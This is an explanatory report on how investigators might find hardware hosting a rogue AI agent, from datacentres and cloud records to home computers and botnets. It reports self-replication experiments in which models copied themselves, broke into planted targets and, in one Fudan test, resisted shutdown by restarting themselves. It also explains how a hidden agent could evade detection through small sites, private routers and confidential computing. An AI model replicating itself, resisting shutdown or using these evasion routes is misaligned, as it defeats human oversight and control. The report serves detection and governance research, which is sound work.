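When network evidence runs out, investigators can search for places that could house the machines. A running processor uses electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, whatever route its traffic takes. Both are easy to notice at a large datacentre, but a small one's electricity use and cooling look much like those of other buildings.

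### Power use by size

Most studies count AI processors in units of Nvidia's H100, which draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network equipment and the cooling roughly double that. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put 100,000 H100s with their servers and network at about 150 megawatts (MW), or 1.5 kilowatts (kW) each. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a rounder 1 kW. At full load with inefficient cooling, the figure could reach 2 kW. An average of 1.4 kW, cooling included, gives these estimates:

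| Processors | Approximate draw | Comparable electricity customers | Cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 kW | A house charging an electric car | Nothing unusual |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | A large hospital, hotel or cold-storage warehouse | Air-cooled chillers, as on many commercial buildings |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | A factory, a cryptocurrency mine or another datacentre | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |

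One eight-processor server can hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, so a single copy of even a very large model is far too small for this kind of search to find. A thousand such copies would draw about 11 MW, which would stand out in one building but go unnoticed if the servers were spread across a thousand buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images can identify datacentres only above about 10 MW. Cooling towers and similar equipment make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and they are usually found at very large buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside it would be unusual. A 1 MW site uses the same cooling equipment as a supermarket, and 100 processors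 fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10 MW limit is also consistent with a test of a satellite-image classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every datacentre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are weak evidence for a threshold, and intelligence agencies have better images than the public does.

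Electricity companies can look for datacentres by their power use. A busy datacentre draws nearly the same amount around the clock, while most buildings use less at night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, however. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 datacentres above 10 MW worldwide, and a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. An electricity company can therefore see a 10 MW load without knowing its purpose. But it does know what the customer claims to be doing, and a mismatch, such as a furniture warehouse that draws 14 MW all night, would justify an inspection. At 100 kW, there are millions of similar customers. An operator who generates power on site doesn't appear in the company's records, though the generators may be visible from above.

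A host that runs a model only occasionally is even harder to recognise, because its processors use far less power when idle.

### How researchers map large datacentres

Epoch AI, a research group, maintains the most detailed public map of AI datacentres. It hears of most sites through news, company announcements, social media and existing databases, then looks for them in satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI datacentre from a warehouse or factory:

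- cooling units with fans, around the building or on its roof
- rows of backup generators, usually diesel
- an electrical substation nearby

Permits often provide details that are missing from the images. Backup generators pollute the air, so a US operator normally needs an air quality permit, which states the number and power of the generators. Some permit applications also include blueprints and the owner's name.

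Epoch AI then estimates the site's computing power from its cooling equipment:

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A datacentre's cooling capacity includes an overhead for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google datacentre in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to a capacity of about 212 MW.

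Most estimates are less exact. The cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be correct within a factor of 1.4. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size.

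The first version of Epoch AI's datacentre map included 13 of the largest US sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an estimate that the map covered 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. The map's estimated coverage reached 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

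Most of the missing half is missing because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, not because it is hidden. Epoch AI says that it misses many datacentres below 100 MW. Some large buildings are also hard to assess from above. For example, Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

Sales figures give a rough idea of how many AI chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and they expect most of the rest to be traceable too. That would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for about 125,000 servers with eight chips each. Knowing who owns a traced chip doesn't necessarily reveal which building it is in.

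The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are better for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one. It compared images of a datacentre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its developer's announcements. A press release of 21 April 2025 described the steel structures as complete, but an image from 3 April showed that the builders hadn't finished the foundations. At xAI's Colossus datacentre in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15. Researchers or residents already knew where both sites were.

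Infrared images can show whether a building is in use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a datacentre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly, but satellites probably cannot tell AI datacentres from other kinds. The satellite company SatVu advertises thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK. At that resolution, an image can show which part of a large site is warm, but not what the machines are calculating.

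### Whether a state could hide a datacentre

Researchers have studied hidden datacentres mainly because a government might use one to break a treaty limiting AI. A government could also shelter a rogue agent, or fail to notice one running on its own secret machines.

Teague and colleagues examined an extreme case, 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, because undersea cables already carry far more than the 150 MW needed and seawater would remove the heat. Repairs would be the hardest part. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per processor, 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour, and many of the faults require somebody to unplug a part or clean it. A state could install many spares, but at great cost and with long delays.

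Teague and colleagues think heat at the surface would rarely reveal an underwater datacentre, except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would do slightly better, but analysts might not recognise the sound. The site would be easiest to detect during construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need similar pressure-resistant hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Those ships normally broadcast their positions. A partly submerged datacentre off Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, so the one in the study would be about 65 times as large. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites, or ordinary buildings disguised as industrial facilities, much more likely.

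The study's main objection applies to training a model, which ties thousands of processors together so that one fault can halt them all. Running a finished model is easier because if one of a thousand separate servers fails, the other 999 keep working. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years without repairs, and fewer than 1% failed. Secretly hosting copies of a rogue agent, underwater or anywhere else, would therefore be easier than the project in the study.

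Researchers disagree somewhat about whether large sites on land can be hidden. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, says that datacentres of the size used for the most advanced models cannot be, because they use too much power and space. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although sites near the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since the largest datacentres now draw several times as much power as 100,000 H100s. Neither study involved searching for a real hidden site, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that the effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain.

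Small sites are the bigger problem. Rahman modelled a developer who splits training between sites joined by ordinary internet connections, each with the computing power of at most 16 H100s. With 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware, the developer could exceed the threshold at which the EU AI Act imposes safety evaluations. Each site would draw too little power to stand out, and an inspector who found one might be unable to prove it was part of a larger operation. Copies of a rogue agent need even less contact with one another than parts of a training run, so an inspector would have the same difficulty linking them.

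*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would ban groups of more than 16 chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They have enough memory for two copies of a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter, so a few copies could run on unmonitored machines even if everyone complied.

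Satellites cannot detect datacentres below a certain size, so investigators depend on people and records to find them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends suppliers' records, whistleblower programmes and inspections, including checks for hidden rooms in datacentres. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip remain useful when the computing is spread over many small sites. A rogue agent on a single rented server may have no employees of its own to report it, but the cloud company has employees who might.

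Interviewees in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) also favoured network evidence over hardware evidence for small systems. One called monitoring traffic to the addresses of companies that run models "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". This would miss an agent with its own copy of the weights. A security engineer said of attempts to flag unusual behaviour on servers automatically, "we never really succeeded at that".

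### Illegal cryptocurrency mines as a field test

Authorities have much more experience of finding hidden cryptocurrency mines, which are groups of specialised computers that earn digital coins by doing calculations. Like an AI server, a mining machine draws a lot of power, gives off heat and noise, and otherwise needs only an internet connection. Malaysia, China and Iran have searched for mines on a large scale.

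Cryptocurrency mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator buys electricity properly and pays tax, so the authorities look mainly for stolen power. An electricity company can detect a bypassed meter by comparing the power it sends to a neighbourhood with the total its customers' meters record. According to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025), the national electricity company uses smart meters and keeps an internal database of suspects. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones that look for unexpected heat above shops and abandoned houses, and police with handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Some miners install heat shields and keep moving between empty buildings. Others play recorded birdsong to cover the noise of their machines.

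Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025) gives an official count of 13,827 cryptocurrency-mining premises between 2020 and August 2025, with losses of 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion). From 2022 to May 2026, authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids and made 629 arrests, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines per raid. At 3 kW per machine, a typical figure for recent models, the average mine would have drawn about 75 kW, roughly as much as seven eight-processor AI servers. Malaysia has therefore found thousands of sites far smaller than any that researchers can pick out in satellite images.

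It didn't find the mines quickly. The losses average about 330,000 ringgit per site, which would buy 660,000 kilowatt-hours at 0.50 ringgit each, roughly the commercial price. A 75 kW mine uses that much in about a year. This estimate is crude because the figures for losses and machines cover different periods and sites vary enormously. But even if it is five times too high, the average mine ran for more than two months, far longer than the roughly ten days investigators would have if a rogue agent's copies doubled every week.

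We can also learn little from the Malaysian figures about operators who pay for their power. The Star reports that miners moved into a nearly empty shopping mall in early 2022 and that their machines were gone by early 2025, but only after a video of them went viral on TikTok. The newspaper doesn't say this mine was illegal. The case shows how long a large, noisy installation can operate in a public building without attracting much attention if nobody has a reason to object.

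China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021 and made more use of network data to find miners. Most miners connect to a mining pool, a service that combines the work of many machines, and this traffic is recognisable. The telecoms regulator in Jiangsu province found 4,502 IP addresses involved in mining, about a fifth of them at public institutions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which uses the IP addresses that pools record to estimate where miners are, put China's share of world Bitcoin mining at zero in July and August 2021 and at 22% in September. The Centre thought many miners had probably continued in secret behind foreign proxies. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's share was about 14%, which implies at least several hundred thousand machines. Not all of these have necessarily escaped detection, because some local officials may tolerate mines they know about.

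In Iran, cheap subsidised electricity encourages people to mine cryptocurrency without the required licence. The state electricity company, Tavanir, looked for unusual consumption and paid informants. In August 2024 it offered one million tomans, or about $20, for each unlicensed machine reported, and said it had already found about 230,000. Yet in 2025 the head of Tehran's electricity distributor estimated that 427,000 machines were running in the country, over 95% of them without a licence.

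An official gave a much higher estimate after Iran shut down most internet access during its war with Israel in June 2025. Electricity demand fell by 2,400 MW, which he attributed to more than 900,000 unlicensed machines going offline. That is about 2.7 kW per machine, so he seems to have counted the whole fall as mining. The war had also closed businesses and driven people out of Tehran, so the real number was probably lower. The gap between the two estimates shows how little the authorities knew about the mines they had missed.

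Police looking for a rogue agent would have some advantages over those looking for cryptocurrency mines, since they would be after one system and could give it much higher priority. But an AI host can pay its electricity bill and sit among thousands of legitimate AI servers, and it has no equivalent of a mining pool unless it uses a central service. The crackdowns are good evidence that a determined state can find many small sites but won't find all of them.

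### From a building to a customer

Investigators who find a datacentre with 10,000 AI processors still don't know which of its customers, if any, is running the agent. Epoch AI says it sometimes cannot tell who uses a site even after analysing it thoroughly, because the contracts are secret. One company may own the building, a second the servers and a third the service that customers use. If a customer owns its servers and rents only floor space, the building's owner may know little more than how much power and network capacity that customer uses.

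A cloud company has much better records, usually including:

- the customer's name, email address, payment method and login addresses
- instructions to create, copy or delete a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others), with the time and the credential used
- the physical server that held each virtual machine, and the IP address it had
- hours of use for each type of processor, for billing

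With an IP address and an exact time, the company can identify the virtual machine, then the account, then every other machine under that account. It can also look for other accounts with the same payment card or login address, which could expose every copy of the AI system at once.

Without an IP address, a cloud company can still narrow the search by ruling out every customer who has never rented enough processors to hold the model. A large company might be left with thousands of candidates, nearly all of them innocent.

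Some records disappear quickly. Amazon's cloud service shows customers 90 days of account-management history by default, and Google's keeps its equivalent for 400 days. Customers can often choose whether to keep records of network connections, which list addresses and amounts of data but not contents. The companies may keep further records for their own security, but they don't publish full details. The standard logs also don't show what happens inside a virtual machine. They can show that a customer started a server with eight AI processors and received 500 GB of data, but not that the data was a model's weights.

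### Identity checks

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

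President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal's AI-reporting part in January 2025. The identity checks come from an older order, which he signed in January 2021, but they had still not become a rule more than a year after public comments closed in April 2024. Without such a rule, American cloud companies have no general duty to verify their customers' identities, although sanctions law forbids them to serve certain people and many check payment cards to prevent fraud. This explains how the participant in the replication debate could rent powerful servers without an identity check.

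India has had stricter requirements since 2022. Datacentres, cloud companies and companies that rent out servers must record each customer's validated name and address, the IP addresses they assign to the customer, and the customer's purpose in using the service. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The same rules cover commercial proxy services, and several of those companies responded by removing their servers from India. China also requires real-name registration for many network services. Customers can avoid these checks by renting from a company in a country that doesn't require them.

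The EU has concentrated on giving police faster access to data held by service providers. A regulation that took effect on 18 August 2026 lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation doesn't require providers to verify their customers' names.

Identity checks would work best when an agent has escaped the control of an honest operator, because the account details are real and the operator probably wants to help. The checks are much weaker against someone who opens an account under another person's name or pays somebody to pass them.

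### Stolen accounts and resellers

If a cloud account has been stolen, its customer records lead investigators to the victim. In 2021, Google examined 50 recently compromised customer systems in its cloud and found that 86% were being used to mine cryptocurrency. In 58% of cases, the intruders had downloaded mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in. An identity check when the account was opened would not have stopped them. An unexpected bill can expose this kind of theft, but only if somebody reads it, and a large company might not notice one extra server. The victim can at least give investigators permission to examine the machine, and the login records may contain the intruder's IP address.

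Resellers add another company to the trace. The cloud company's records may show only that a reseller rented 200 servers, while the reseller knows which of its own customers used each one. If the reseller is abroad or keeps poor records, the trace may stop there. The cloud company can still suspend the reseller's whole account, but that would also disconnect the reseller's legitimate customers. It could instead switch off only the virtual machine that investigators have identified and require the reseller to name the customer before restoring it, though the agent may have moved by then.

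### What confidential computing hides

A cloud company can normally read the memory of any virtual machine on its servers. If police have a legal order, the company can copy that memory for investigators before switching the machine off. Confidential computing prevents this by encrypting the memory with a key that never leaves the processor, so the company can read only scrambled data. Banks and hospitals use it to protect sensitive records on rented machines. Some AI processors, including the H100, also support it.

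A customer also needs to know that the protection is on, so the processor measures the software it loads and signs the result, which is called attestation. The customer compares the measurement with the expected value before sending any secrets. An innocent customer could also use attestation to show investigators that a machine was running a particular published program. This evidence would be incomplete if the program later loaded a model without measuring it.

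Under confidential computing, the cloud company still knows which physical server is in use, which account pays for it, which processors it uses and how long it has been running. It can see how much data goes in and out, and the IP addresses at the other end. It can also switch the machine off, because confidential computing protects secrecy but doesn't guarantee that the machine will keep running.

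Physical attacks can also sometimes break this secrecy. In October 2025, researchers published one called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. It requires access to the server's memory connections, which a cooperative datacentre could give to police. But it is a laboratory technique, and setting it up without interrupting a running server may be impossible.

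With confidential computing, responders have less reason to delay cutting the power, because they probably couldn't have read the evidence in memory anyway.

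## AI systems on consumer machines: copying experiments and internet scans

The methods that work for datacentres would be little help in finding an AI system that moved onto home computers, because no cloud company keeps records of those machines and their power use isn't unusual. Laboratory experiments give some idea of whether an AI system could move itself to a new machine, and internet scans show how many people already run models on their own machines.

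### Copying to a machine that researchers supplied

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first widely discussed tests of AI self-replication. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that two models copied themselves in more than half of their attempts. Pan, Dai and colleagues then tested 32 open-weight models ten times each in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They told each model to replicate itself and gave it the password for a service that would supply a second machine. An attempt succeeded if a new copy of the model and its agent program were running on that machine and answered a greeting.

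Eleven of the 32 models managed this at least once. Two of them, with 32 billion and 123 billion parameters, succeeded in seven of ten attempts. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, with about 14 billion parameters, succeeded in three of ten, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

The models had to plan the steps themselves and install missing software. But they started with a folder containing the weights, the agent program and scripts to launch the model. They didn't have to break into anything, and nobody was trying to stop them.

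Both "machines" were containers on one server with eight Nvidia A800 datacentre processors, one reserved for the copy. Pan and colleagues point out that a 14-billion-parameter model can run on a mid-range PC, but they didn't try it on one. Home broadband would have slowed the copying. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, sending 7 GB of weights takes about 47 minutes, and the researchers stopped the smaller models after 40 minutes. Downloading the weights from a public site instead could avoid this delay.

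The Fudan team also tested a 72-billion-parameter model. When they told it to prevent its process from being killed, it installed a program that restarted the agent each time they ended it. In another test, they asked it to keep the system running through an upgrade that would shut it down, and it copied itself to another machine. The team ran the first test's prompt only once. Both prompts asked for something close to survival, so the tests are weak evidence about what a model would do on its own initiative.

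The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, from 2025, tests the steps of self-replication separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing them on new machines and staying in operation. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20, according to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The score overstates reliability because it counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts would pass about half of such tasks. In the tests, models could rent cloud servers but struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running reliably. Claude ran in a datacentre, so the results don't show what a home computer could support.

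### Experiments that include a break-in

In 2026, researchers began testing whether agents could also break into the second machine. In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the target had no defences and ran a web application with one easily exploited flaw, which the researchers had planted. The agent received a single prompt telling it to break in, copy a model and agent program to the target, and start them.

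Qwen3.6-27B, running on one A100 datacentre processor, copied itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so it copied an open-weight model instead, and succeeded in 29 of 36 runs. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36. Today's models are more capable, so these rates are probably out of date.

Some copies made further copies. After one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If a population of copies doubled at that pace, investigators would have to remove the average copy within about 77 minutes to stop its growth. But the researchers had given every machine an 80 GB processor and a planted flaw, and had told each copy which machine to target next. An agent outside the laboratory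 would have to find such machines itself.

Chains were also unreliable. In the container tests, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Without retries, all three steps would succeed in about one of every 1,000 attempts.

How the weights reach a new machine affects tracing. In most successful runs, the agent sent them directly from one machine to the next, which would link the two hosts in network records. In a few, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, as hobbyists do every day. Hugging Face then has a record of the download, but nothing in the download itself identifies the earlier host.

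Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Their worm used an open-weight model to choose a different attack for each target, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. The researchers released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. In a week, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network.

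The model needed an 80 GB processor, and only five of the 33 machines counted as having one. Copies on the other machines sent their questions to a machine that could run the model. To save hardware, the researchers supplied the answers from a shared pool of processors during the main runs. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a new machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

The test network was much easier to attack than a well-defended one. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine. None had antivirus software, an active firewall or a program watching for intruders. Guan and colleagues call the density of flaws artificial, and say the experiment doesn't measure whether the worm could find scarce targets or evade active monitoring. More than half of the worm's individual break-in attempts failed, and on a monitored network each failure could have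 raised an alarm. The worm also took about five days to reach half the machines, which would have given defenders time to respond.

The worm left recognisable traces, including connections on unusual ports and the reuse of stolen passwords across machines. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of concealment, so a criminal's version might be harder to spot, but any version with this design would have to send queries from weak machines to stronger ones. An investigator who found an infected camera could follow that traffic to a machine running the model. Guan and colleagues stress that the worm has no single point of failure, because copies switch to another model host when one disappears. But removing all the model hosts would leave the remaining copies unable to plan anything.

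The worm in *AgentWorm* spreads instructions instead of a model. It needs no powerful processor and sends very little data, because each infected agent keeps using the model its owner already connected. The worm takes control by changing the agent's configuration files, and an investigator would have to examine the machine to see those changes.

None of the experiments that copied a model used a home computer. The closest was the one with Qwen3.6-27B, which at 4 bits per parameter would need about 14 GB and barely fit on a 16 GB gaming card, but Palisade Research ran it on a processor with five times as much memory. The experiments are good evidence that an agent can copy a model to a suitable, poorly protected machine, but they don't show how many home computers would be suitable.

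### What internet scans have found

Many people run models on their own machines with Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and answers requests from other software. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting lets anyone on the internet use it, unless a router or firewall blocks them.

*Silent Brothers* reports a survey of these exposed servers by SentinelLABS (SentinelOne's research team) and Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

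Far fewer hosts were available at any one time. The scans found 36% of the hosts only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. Some home computers may also have been counted more than once, because broadband providers change customers' addresses. The more relevant figure for an agent looking for somewhere to run is the group of about 5,000 hosts that had capable models and were available 87% of the time on average.

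The estimated share of hosts on home connections depends on how the researchers classified the networks. Fixed-line telecoms networks, which include home broadband providers, had 56% of the hosts under one method. Under another, telecoms and residential networks had 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. Neither figure is a direct count of homes, because small businesses use the same providers.

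Between 16% and 19% of the hosts, or roughly 28,000 to 33,000, were on networks that the survey couldn't classify. SentinelLABS calls this part of the infrastructure anonymous because there is no clear owner to contact, though a network provider may still know who the owners are. For the other hosts, the survey identified the type of network but didn't name the owners.

Most exposed servers run small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, and 72% of the model files used 4-bit formats. Nearly half the hosts advertised "tool calling", which means that a model can produce a correctly formatted request for an action, but an agent program still has to carry it out. SentinelLABS describes tool calling as the ability to run code and use other systems, which overstates what a scan can show.

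### Why a scan misses most private models

A scanner sends a short message to each address and records which ones reply. IPv4, the older address type, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so a scanner that checks a million a second can cover them all in a little over an hour. It will miss a model that accepts requests only from its own computer, which is the default setting in Ollama. It will also miss most machines behind a home router, because routers normally discard incoming messages that no device in the house has requested.

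An agent can fetch its instructions and send its results through connections it opens itself, as a web browser does, so it doesn't need to accept incoming ones. An operator who wants to reach the machine from outside can require a password or use an unusual port. Blind scanning is impractical with IPv6, the newer type of internet address, because a single home commonly has 2⁶⁴ possible addresses, and checking them all at a million a second would take more than 500,000 years.

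The survey therefore counts people who left a server open, usually by mistake or for convenience. There could be many times more private models that don't accept outside requests, and the scans can't be used to estimate how many. Anyone hiding a rogue agent would probably run it on one of these uncounted models.

Even when a server answers, a scan mostly shows which models it offers. An investigator looking for a particular model could use that list to narrow the search, but tens of thousands of hosts offer the same few popular models, and an operator can rename a model's file.

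### The malware agent that looked for exposed models

Criminals also scan for exposed models, because they can use them without paying or opening an account. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the company Vectoral put online in late October 2026. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests only checked what was there, and about 6% of the addresses asked a model to write something.

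Some people who find exposed models try to use them to run attack software. In March 2026, Zenity Labs recorded somebody connecting a decoy to HexStrike AI, which lets a model operate more than 150 security tools. On 12 June, Sysdig observed an attacker using exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool.

Symantec published the most detailed case on 21 October 2026. Its researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. During the summer, an agent program contacted the decoy and sent its complete instructions, apparently for a real model to carry out. According to Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, the instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and came with about 74 tools. The model was supposed to look for new targets, steal passwords and data, and install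 cryptocurrency-mining software. According to Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the agent's targets included other exposed model servers and company systems that pass requests to paid AI accounts.

Symantec observed these instructions and the list of tools directly, but it inferred the agent's behaviour from them because the decoy never ran the tools. So the capture doesn't show that the agent broke into any system, or that a real model could have followed such long instructions. A day later, a second request arrived from a different address with a hidden script for installing mining software. Markovic describes the address as "rotated", which implies that the same people sent both requests, but a change of address alone doesn't prove that. The decoy also logged more than 127,000 other requests, mostly from people or programs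 looking for models and trying stolen keys.

An agent like this is hard to trace because its model runs on a stranger's server. If investigators find the server, its owner is another victim, who may have kept no record of the requests. Shutting down that server also achieves little while thousands of others are available.

An agent that relies on models hosted on other servers has to send its instructions to every server it uses, and it can't easily tell a decoy from a real one. A decoy gives investigators the agent's full instructions, its tools and an address to start from, which is more than any other outsider is likely to get. Investigators might learn much more from a decoy that returned real answers, but they would risk helping with an attack. An agent that brings its own model never contacts a decoy in search of one.

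### One model across many home computers

A model too large for one home computer can run on several. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives each computer a few consecutive layers. The first computer runs its layers and sends the resulting numbers over the internet to the second, and so on. After the last computer finishes, the software chooses a token, and the process repeats for the next token.

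The delay between computers limits the speed:

time per token = number of computers × (calculation time + network delay)

Suppose each computer takes 10 ms to calculate and 30 ms to send its result. Ten computers working in sequence would take 400 ms per token, or 2.5 tokens a second. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about 50 computers that can each spare 10 GB. Those 50 would take two seconds per token, or 20 minutes for a 600-token reply.

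Actual systems have reached similar speeds. Petals ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on consumer graphics cards at about one token a second. Its developers later reported up to six tokens a second for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and up to four for the 180-billion-parameter version of Falcon. More recent software includes Parallax, which also works over the internet, and prima.cpp, which is designed for devices in one home. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that prima.cpp ran a 70-billion-parameter model on four home devices at about 1.5 tokens a second. These speeds are slow for a chat but may be enough for an agent that runs continuously.

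Splitting a model also makes it fragile, because every layer has to be available. If each of 50 computers is online 95% of the time, all 50 are online together only about 8% of the time. With two computers for each part, every part is available about 88% of the time, but investigators have twice as many hosts to find.

The traffic between the computers is small but very regular. For Llama 2, each computer passes on 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. At six tokens a second, that is about 0.8 megabits per second, less than most video calls. A network provider wouldn't notice the volume, but it could see messages of nearly the same size going to the same few addresses for hours. As with chatbot traffic, encryption doesn't hide this pattern. Online games and other steady connections could look similar, so the pattern is more useful for checking a suspected machine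 than for searching millions of homes.

The connections are more useful once investigators have found one of the computers. It needs an address to send its messages to, so its records may lead to the others one by one. In a Petals group, a shared directory lists which layers each computer holds, and anyone who joins the group can read it. A private group is harder to join, and computers behind home routers can communicate through a relay, which hides their addresses from a scan and sometimes from each other. If all the devices are in one house, as with prima.cpp, the traffic between them never reaches the internet provider.

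### Which machines can be found from outside

What an outsider can find depends mainly on which connections a machine makes or accepts.

| Consumer host | What an outsider may find | What requires access to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A model server that answers strangers | Its address and the models it offers | Who has been using it, and for what |
| An agent program that uses a model elsewhere | Its connections to the model's host | Its instructions and stored memory |
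| One of several computers sharing a model | Regular traffic and the addresses of other members | Which layers it holds, if the group is private |
| A computer running both the model and the agent program | The address from which it acts, if it doesn't use a proxy | Whether it is running a model at all |
| A switched-off or disconnected computer with stored weights | Nothing | Everything |

The hardest case is a computer that runs both the model and the agent program, because it can be active without showing a scanner or network provider any sign of the model. Even if investigators trace the agent's address to a household, someone still has to search the computers there for the model.

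The owner or the police can quickly check a computer for an AI model if the disk isn't encrypted, because weights are files of several gigabytes and a running model fills much of the graphics card's memory. But finding a popular open-weight model proves very little by itself, so they would also have to look for the agent's own instructions, memory or stolen passwords.

Antivirus companies already have software on hundreds of millions of computers and could use it to search those machines remotely for a file known to belong to a particular rogue agent. They would first need a sample of the file, and the search would miss computers whose operators had switched the antivirus software off.

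## How botnets have been traced and dismantled

Police and security companies have disconnected millions of hijacked consumer devices without searching for them one by one. This is possible because infected devices regularly contact a shared command channel, which can expose all of them at once. These cases are the closest anyone has come in practice to hunting for a rogue agent on other people's machines, although the programs were much simpler than an AI system.

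### From one sample to a list of addresses

Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of Android television boxes, shows how a trace usually proceeds. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed*, a report by researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, covers the first four steps:

1. **Capture a sample.** On 24 October 2025, a partner gave XLab a copy of the malware.
2. **Find the command channel.** The researchers took the program apart and decrypted the domain names it contacted. So many devices were looking up one of these names that it ranked second in Cloudflare's list of the world's most popular domains. A week later it passed Google.
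3. **Redirect the channel.** A newer sample, captured on 30 November, contained a domain that XLab was able to register before the operators did. Infected devices then began contacting XLab's server.
4. **Count the devices.** Between 3 and 5 December, the server received connections from about 2.7 million different IP addresses.
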